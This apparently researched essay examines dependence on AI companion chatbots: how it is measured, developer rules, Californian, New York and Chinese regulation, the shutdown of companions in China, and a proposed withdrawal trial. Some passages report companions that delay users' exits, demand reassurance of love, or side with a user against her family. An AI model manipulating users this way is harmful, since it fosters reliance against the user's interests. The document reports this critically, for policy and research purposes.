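A high score for separation anxiety may mean that a person would suffer badly without the AI, but the questionnaire alone can't establish this. Some people who dread losing a companion might recover within days, while others might not realize how much they relied on it until it was gone. Even an accurate prediction of distress would not show whether the distress was withdrawal or grief, or whether the AI was still helping the person.

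The wording of a question can also greatly change how large the problem appears. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking with real people. Both shares are more than 100 times OpenAI's 0.15%. Much of the gap must come from the two studies counting different things, although Chinese minors are also not typical ChatGPT users. Without an agreed definition of dependence, a company could choose the measure that makes its product look safest.

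### What developers aim for

Some developers have also published rules for how their models should treat people who rely on them. OpenAI includes such rules in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI told its models to support users' ties with other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This aim is reasonable and, like NICE's advice on medicines, doesn't treat reliance as a harm in itself. But people can endorse their reliance for the wrong reasons. After her week of rebound insomnia, Ruth would have said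 sincerely that she needed her tablets, so a chatbot's question about whether she was happy to keep taking them would have revealed very little.

These documents describe how the models are meant to behave but don't report how often they do so. Outside researchers have measured some related behaviour. Kirk's team, for example, recorded that models were becoming warmer, but warmth is different from encouraging dependence.

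### American laws

American laws on AI companions deal mainly with suicide and child protection. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must have a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

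From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols on suicide. A rise in referrals will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing them. The law limits the reports to the listed information, which does not include dependence, so even a company with good data on dependence could not report it there.

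An earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law does neither.

A second California law, SB 1119, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

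The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in late June. By default, it would limit children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. Chatbots could not discourage children from taking breaks or suggest that they needed to return often. Companies would have to use data from actual use to assess the risk of harm to children, and pay for yearly independent audits. They would send the audits to the state's attorney general in confidence, but qualified researchers could study anonymised data from them. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed the bill on 31 August, so lawmakers had two more months to amend these details.

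This comes closer than SB 243 to making companies look for dependence. Companies would have to assess harms including severe emotional harm, which dependence could cause. But a child who is quietly attached to a chatbot, and would be miserable without it, might not count until the harm became severe.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, is similar to SB 243. According to Just Security, its main duties are to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer. It does not require companies to measure dependence. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect in January 2027 and go further for minors, restricting reward loops and messages in which a chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. These restrictions will not protect adults from the kind of reply that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

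In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or any enforcement action, according to Just Security.

### China's rules

China's rules cover adults as well as children and refer explicitly to dependence. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) provides a translation. The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. They also may not make dependence a goal of the service.

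If a provider finds signs of overdependence in a user, it must remind the user prominently that the content comes from an AI. Anyone who uses the service continuously for more than two hours must also get a reminder about the time. Reminding users that the content comes from an AI may not help much, because several people Chen and colleagues interviewed spoke of their AI as if it were conscious while acknowledging that it was a program.

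It is less clear how hard a provider has to look for dependence. In the last days of 2025, China published draft rules aimed at addiction and other psychological harms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to the law firm William Fry, the draft required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. The final rules have no such explicit duty. A company could therefore benefit from not looking, since it has to warn only the users whose overdependence it discovers. But the final rules also require providers to be capable of warning about overdependence, and a company with no means of detecting it would struggle to show that capability.

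Providers must send a safety assessment to provincial regulators when they launch a service, and again when it passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service and how the provider handles crises, but it has no separate heading for dependence. Long hours of use may be a sign of dependence, but regulators can't tell from them whether someone is dependent or is lonely, housebound and better off with the AI.

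| Law | What companies must measure or report | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Referrals to crisis services; protocols on suicide | Office of Suicide Prevention and the public |
| California, SB 1119 (June 2026 version) | Risks of harm to children; yearly audits | Attorney general; researchers see anonymised data |
| New York | Must detect suicidal thoughts, with no regular report | Nobody routinely |
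| China | Number and ages of users, hours of use, handling of crises | Provincial regulators |

None of these duties includes following users after they stop. But under China's rules, a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the interaction to keep them there. This seems to rule out a companion that delays a user's exit by saying it has "one more thing" to tell them. Users can copy their chat records. A provider that closes a service must announce it in advance if possible, but the rules don't specify how far in advance.

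The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much greater threat to a large company.

### Ten days' notice

The large Chinese companies reacted by removing companions altogether. In early July, the operators of Doubao and Qwen, the country's two most popular AI apps, announced that they would shut down the AI characters that users had created. Tencent had already removed them from its assistant on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March, though only some of them had a companion. Just Security reports that users had ten days' notice. Some parents were relieved, but some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives,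 and others were angry at losing a partner they had talked to every day for two years.

The rules did not ban companions for adults, but they left companies to decide what counted as continuing emotional interaction. The largest companies chose the interpretation that was safest for them. American health systems had similarly turned the CDC's cautious advice on opioids into fixed dose limits. ByteDance, which runs Doubao, directed users to another of its apps, where they could still talk to AI characters, and many smaller apps kept running. Some users may therefore have found a replacement quickly.

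The companies left their general assistants in place, although most people who seek emotional support from AI use them. China's rules exempt work assistants and question-answering tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, and a company may not know when an assistant is no longer exempt. California's definition may cover more assistants because it exempts only chatbots used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

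The shutdown was also a missed chance to test how well dependence can be predicted. Chen's interviewees used Doubao more than any other AI. Researchers could have given Doubao users the questionnaire in early July and contacted them again in August to see whether those with the highest separation anxiety had suffered most and whether they were still suffering.

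## Which mechanisms transfer to AI and which do not

Most people who compare chatbots with drugs have addictive drugs in mind, but the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author Ramos compared them with new medicines. Their *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) called chatbots "de facto clinicians" and their harms iatrogenic. It proposed that regulators require trials before release, proof that the benefits outweigh the risks, and monitoring afterwards. Frances and Ramos acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal, and most of it concerned harms other than dependence, such as chatbots that encouraged suicide or agreed with delusions. They wrote that it was too early to estimate the extent of addiction, but they expected it to be large.

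A month later, in Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), Frances went further, comparing AI companies to drug cartels and predicting that dependence on chatbots would probably be lifelong. Many users had been furious when OpenAI changed ChatGPT that August, and Frances thought they were in withdrawal and "needed their fix". But anger or grief could explain their reaction just as well, and nobody could know in 2025 that dependence on a product launched in late 2022 would last a lifetime. Frances conceded in the same article that it was far too early to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals. The following March, in *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), he and another co-author, Noorily, also listed benefits, such as company for housebound people and conversation practice for people with social anxiety. They called for research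 on relationships that last years.

*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told *The New York Times* about patients who used chatbots. Most of the experiences they described were bad, and some clinicians were treating patients as if they had an addiction. But clinicians rarely meet people whose chatbot use goes well.

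Critics reply that the comparison turns ordinary behaviour into illness. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, counted at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that a behaviour is an addiction only if there is convincing evidence of harm, distress, impaired control and trouble functioning, and they found no such evidence for chatbots. Borrowed criteria can also make the comparison look right whether or not it is. Drug questionnaires ask whether people use more than they used to, which can be a sign of tolerance, but a student who has just discovered that ChatGPT explains chemistry well would also answer yes. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of this research, nevertheless describes several studies that define dependence on chatbots partly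 by tolerance and withdrawal.

Shen (2026) accepts that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as a disorder, but worries about leaving real problems undiagnosed. Another review, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, suggests reserving "dependence" for cases in which people lose control or function worse, rather than applying it to anyone who is attached to an AI or uses it constantly.

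That is a reasonable definition of addiction, but it would exclude Ruth, the invented patient who took sleeping pills. She never lost control of her use and functioned well while taking them, yet she had a terrible week when she stopped. Evidence against chatbot addiction is therefore not evidence against dependence like hers. Drug cartels are also a poor model for this kind of dependence. Whether prescribed medicines are a better model depends on which of their mechanisms also operate in AI.

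### Mechanisms that plausibly carry over

Quick relief from a painkiller or sleeping pill rewards the person for taking it, so she is more likely to take it the next time she feels bad. Emotionally supportive AI probably encourages repeated use in the same way. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness each day for a week. Kirk and colleagues found that participants who were sadder when the week's conversations ended also tended to be more interested in future AI companionship. That is only a correlation, and most people assigned to use Replika in Guingrich and Graziano's trial stopped using it afterward. Relief may well encourage repeated use among people who are already lonely or upset, but not everyone who tries a companion becomes a regular user.

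With some drugs, the benefit also fades while people keep taking them. The best evidence of this in AI is Kirk's finding that liking fell and wanting rose in some participants, but much of the rise in wanting came just before the trial ended. Two other results avoid that problem because they compare people who discussed their emotions with people who debated policy, and the trial ended for both. Over the month, the emotional conversations became about 5 points less helpful relative to the policy debates, on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet the gap in reliance between the groups grew from 7 points to 10.

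So people relied more on conversations that were helping them less. The changes are small, though, and part of the reliance score measured whether people acted on the AI's advice, which is more natural when the subject is their own life. With drug tolerance, a larger dose usually restores the effect. No one has tested whether longer conversations restore a chatbot's appeal, so some of the fading could be boredom. This mechanism is plausible but needs a second trial.

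Patients and doctors have often taken distress after stopping a drug as proof that the patient needed it. The same mistake can happen without a drug, whenever stopping causes temporary distress and restarting relieves it. Someone who deletes her AI companion, feels awful for three days and reinstalls it may conclude that she can't cope without it, though she might have felt fine in another week. Stories from people who went back to their chatbots fit this pattern, but no study has followed such people long enough to show that they were wrong. If Frances attributes a user's distress to withdrawal when the chatbot was helping her, he makes the opposite mistake and dismisses a real loss.

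The comparison between drugs and AI is strongest for short tests, which can make either product look better than it is. A drug trial that lasts a few weeks can show that a sleeping pill works without showing how hard it is to stop. Similarly, the warm chatbots in Kirk's trial lost most of their early advantage within a month. The problem may be worse with AI because a company can train its next model on people's first impressions, whereas a badly designed drug trial doesn't change the drug itself.

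Forced opioid tapers suggest that removing something people rely on, without their agreement or much help, can harm them. Distressed language increased on Reddit after companies changed or withdrew AI companions, particularly when users lost a way of relating to the companion or got no practical help. Whether the app still works doesn't seem to matter much. Do and colleagues identified five cases in which a company restricted what users could do or discuss with a companion. Users could still open the app in all five, but the researchers judged that each restriction had seriously interrupted the relationship.

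Moving to another company may not help either. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of China's new rules, notes that a new provider is subject to the same restrictions. Similarly, a patient gains little by changing doctors if every clinic applies the same dose limit. Kim and colleagues found no commercial cost to warning users before an ending, but their experiment had only 26 participants and could easily have missed one.

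The evidence for short-term distress after an imposed ending is fairly good, but nobody has shown lasting harm. The most serious danger of opioid tapering, a fatal overdose on returning to the old dose, has no counterpart in AI.

### Mechanisms that do not

Receptor adaptation does not transfer to chatbots, because there is no drug for receptors to adapt to. That doesn't rule out addiction, since people can learn to depend on something without taking a drug, as some do with gambling. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, treat heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, which requires no intoxicating substance.

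But a learned habit doesn't necessarily cause rebound. The AI equivalent of benzodiazepine rebound would be a person who is lonelier after giving up her AI companion than she was before she started using it. No study has shown this, and few could have, because most didn't measure loneliness before people began using AI.

Seizures after abrupt withdrawal come from physical adaptation to a drug, so there is no reason to expect them in people who stop using a chatbot. Doctors therefore have no equivalent medical reason to forbid stopping abruptly, but doing so could still be dangerous for someone who relies on an AI companion to get through suicidal thoughts.

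Hyperbolic tapering doesn't transfer to AI either. It requires a measurable dose, a known curve linking dose to effect, and some reason to think that withdrawal follows the curve. Antidepressants meet the first two conditions. *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants* combines 17 studies of 294 people. Occupancy of the serotonin transporter, the protein these drugs block, rises quickly at low doses and levels off at about 80% around the lowest dose doctors usually recommend.

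AI use has no agreed unit of dose. Minutes are easy to count, but five minutes of confiding in a companion may matter more than an hour of homework help. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the time people spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference to how much stopping reduced their loneliness.

Warmth is a more promising measure because Kirk and colleagues could set it precisely, but their results would be a poor guide to tapering. They found that attachment peaked at moderate warmth. If one person's attachment changes with warmth in the same way that it differed between groups, a company that halved the warmth of its warmest companion would make users more attached.

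Cutting down on AI use gradually may still help, because it gives people time to find other company, but there is no evidence that the last reductions need to be tiny.

### What AI adds

Many users grieve when a company takes their AI companion away, whereas Ruth might have missed her tablets but wouldn't have mourned them. In Kirk's trial, warm chatbots moved people's view of the AI about 14 points out of 100 away from "tool" and towards "friend". *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, 2026) therefore compares losing a companion with the end of therapy as well as with drug withdrawal. It cites a study in which clients who had agreed with their counsellor to finish felt prepared, while those whose counsellor ended the sessions felt disappointed and worried. The end of therapy is the better comparison for grief, but a good therapist has a duty to the client and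 plans the ending with her, whereas a company may shut the service down without involving the user.

Grief also makes it harder to design a gentle ending. A company that makes a companion colder before retiring it, so that users become less attached, may make the farewell worse for them. In Kirk's trial, 16% of participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–4% for the other versions.

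A conversation with an AI takes time that could have gone to a friend, whereas swallowing a tablet takes seconds. Talking to the AI may also remove a reason to call the friend. In Zhao's trial, people who gave up AI saw others more and became slightly less lonely, which supports this kind of displacement. An exploratory analysis suggests that loneliness fell both because they spent more time with people and because they enjoyed it more. Enjoyment seemed to contribute about twice as much (0.054 versus 0.025 of a standard deviation), but the estimates are too uncertain to rank the two. Two weeks after the trial, people who had stopped for the full fortnight also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, a difference that had not appeared by the end of the trial.

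These participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Displacement could be greater among people who use AI for company, because an AI companion is a closer substitute for friends. It could also be smaller, because some of these people have few friends to see. The evidence on people who use AI for company is only correlational.

AI products can also change overnight or discourage people from leaving. Chen and Hiniker describe a woman whose AI partner constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. When another user's parents opposed her going to a concert, her AI companion suggested that they might not understand how much such fulfilment meant to her. A friend might say the same out of sympathy, but a companion that often takes the user's side against her family could make her rely on it more. The long-term effect of such behaviour is unknown.

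Finally, companion chatbots have no equivalent of the prescriber. Doctors were slow to recognise dependence on medicines, but they knew what a patient was taking, could warn her before she started and could help her to stop. A chatbot user has only the company, which earns more if she keeps using the chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companies face few requirements to plan for the end of a service, and suggests insurance to keep the servers running or contracts that oblige a failing company to release its code. These measures would protect people from losing a companion, but they wouldn't help someone who wants to stop using one.

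Frances and Ramos would give regulators part of the doctor's role by requiring chatbots to be approved before release. But they acknowledge that companies replace their models so quickly that a chatbot would be out of date by the time it was approved. Approval would also do little for an individual user, since even a patient taking an approved sleeping pill needs a doctor to ask after three months whether it still works.

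| Mechanism | Evidence in AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Relief rewards repeated use | Short experiments; many new users still lose interest | Plausible, mainly for people already in distress |
| Benefit fades but seeking continues | One large trial, with small effects | Plausible; needs repeating |
| Distress on stopping mistaken for need | Personal accounts | Plausible; untested |
| Short tests reward immediate appeal | One large trial | Carries over, and may be worse in AI |
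| Imposed, unsupported removal causes harm | Forum posts and one very small experiment | Likely for short-term distress; lasting harm unknown |
| Receptors adapt to a drug | None | Absent |
| Abrupt stopping causes seizures | None | Absent |
| Dose curve for hyperbolic tapering | No unit of dose; attachment peaked at moderate warmth | Does not carry over |
| Grief for a perceived partner | Surveys and many accounts | Specific to AI |
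| Displacement of human contact | One trial, mostly of practical use | Stronger in AI |
| Product changes or discourages leaving | Well documented; long-term effect unknown | Specific to AI |
| No prescriber | True of nearly all use | Specific to AI |

### A trial that would test the comparison

The trial of companion users suggested earlier could test the comparison if it followed people long enough. Researchers could recruit adults who have talked to an AI companion on most days for at least six months. They would randomly assign a third to continue, a third to stop at once, and a third to cut down over eight weeks and then stop, with a weekly call from a trained supporter. Everyone would answer a short survey every evening from two weeks before the change until 12 weeks after it, and again for a week at six and 12 months.

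Daily measurement is feasible, at least for short periods. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten South Korean office workers went without AI for four working days and wrote at least five diary entries a day. The study excluded emotional dependence by design.

If the gradual group did better than those who stopped at once, the reason could be the slower pace or the weekly calls. A fourth group that stopped at once but received the same calls would help separate these effects. The trial of masked benzodiazepine tapers had a similar problem, because its groups also received different therapy.

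The trial should include people who were not lonely before they started using AI companions, for the same reason that Reimer and colleagues tested a heartburn drug on people without heartburn. Choosing people who aren't lonely when they join the trial isn't enough, since their companion may be keeping them from feeling lonely. People's memories of how lonely they were before using AI are also unreliable. The best source of participants would be a long-running survey that had measured people's loneliness before some of them began using companions.

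Researchers would also have to stop participants from switching to another AI. Zhao's team blocked websites in a browser, but many people use companions on their phones, and someone who has given up Replika can confide in ChatGPT instead. Blocking every assistant would also take away a work tool, so any distress might come from missed deadlines rather than the loss of emotional support. A reasonable compromise would be to block companion apps, allow general assistants for practical tasks, and ask participants each evening whether they had used one for comfort.

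The trial would need to be large, because serious dependence may affect only a minority. Suppose stopping makes 15% of people one standard deviation more distressed and has no effect on the rest. The average then changes by only *d* = 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, researchers need about

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people in each, or roughly 700. With three groups and a fifth of participants dropping out, they would have to enrol about 2,600. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to enrol 625, so at that rate they would have to screen about 33,000, and regular companion users are harder to find than ChatGPT users. Repeated surveys would reduce the number somewhat, and a company could invite its own users. Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as a severe reaction and count the people who have one.

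Suppose the group that continues stays at 30 on a distress scale from 0 to 100. The group that stops at once might then follow one of these courses:

| Invented average distress after stopping at once | First week | Week 12 | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary withdrawal | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Loss of a real benefit | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| End of displacement | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| No effect | 30 | 30 | 30 |

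If distress peaked soon after people stopped using the AI and then faded, that would support the comparison with medicines. The support would be stronger if the same pattern appeared in people who had not been lonely before using AI, because they would have had trouble stopping something they could do without. Grief can also peak and fade, so researchers would need to check whether distress was worse in the heaviest users or in the most attached.

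If distress rises and stays high, mainly among people who were lonely beforehand, the companion was probably still helping them. Their reliance would be more like needing insulin than like Ruth's year of tablets, and encouraging them to stop would be a mistake. If people feel better without a bad first week, they were not dependent on the AI, but it was taking the place of something more useful. A precise finding of no effect would be strong evidence against the comparison with medication dependence, at least for people willing to enrol.

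The gradual group would show whether tapering helps or only spreads the distress out. For example, if an abrupt ending added 15 points of distress for ten days, the total would be 150, while a taper that added three points for 60 days would total 180, making it gentler each day but worse overall. Many people would still prefer the taper, and its lower peak might be safer for vulnerable people. If the gradual group's peak distress were also higher, that would suggest that a drawn-out ending prolongs grief.

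Randomly assigning adults to stop is ethically defensible because nobody knows whether stopping would help or harm them. Such a trial would have to exclude children and people who have recently been suicidal or psychotic, so it would reveal little about the people who cause most concern. For high-risk users, Kelly recommends slower endings, earlier referral to human services and human oversight.

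Participants must also be free to return to their companion at any time and find its memory intact. A pause like this would probably cause less grief than a permanent shutdown. The trial would therefore be less useful for predicting what happens when a company closes, but with less grief, any withdrawal would be easier to see.

Zhao's participants lost an $80 bonus if they used AI, which is acceptable for people who mostly want help with work. But someone in a crisis should not have to choose between money and the AI companion that calms her. Researchers should pay people for answering surveys whether or not they stay off AI, even though more of them will then go back to it and any effect of stopping will be harder to detect.

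Researchers would have to warn participants that stopping might be distressing, and the warning could itself cause distress in those who stop. They could ask all participants beforehand how distressing they expect stopping to be, and check whether those who expected the most distress felt the most, but this would not remove the problem.

They would also need a plan for when the weekly calls end. Kelly points out that people in rural areas or with little money may have few alternatives to an AI. A participant who gave up her companion and came to rely on the caller could lose both within a few months, so the caller should help her find lasting support before the calls stop.
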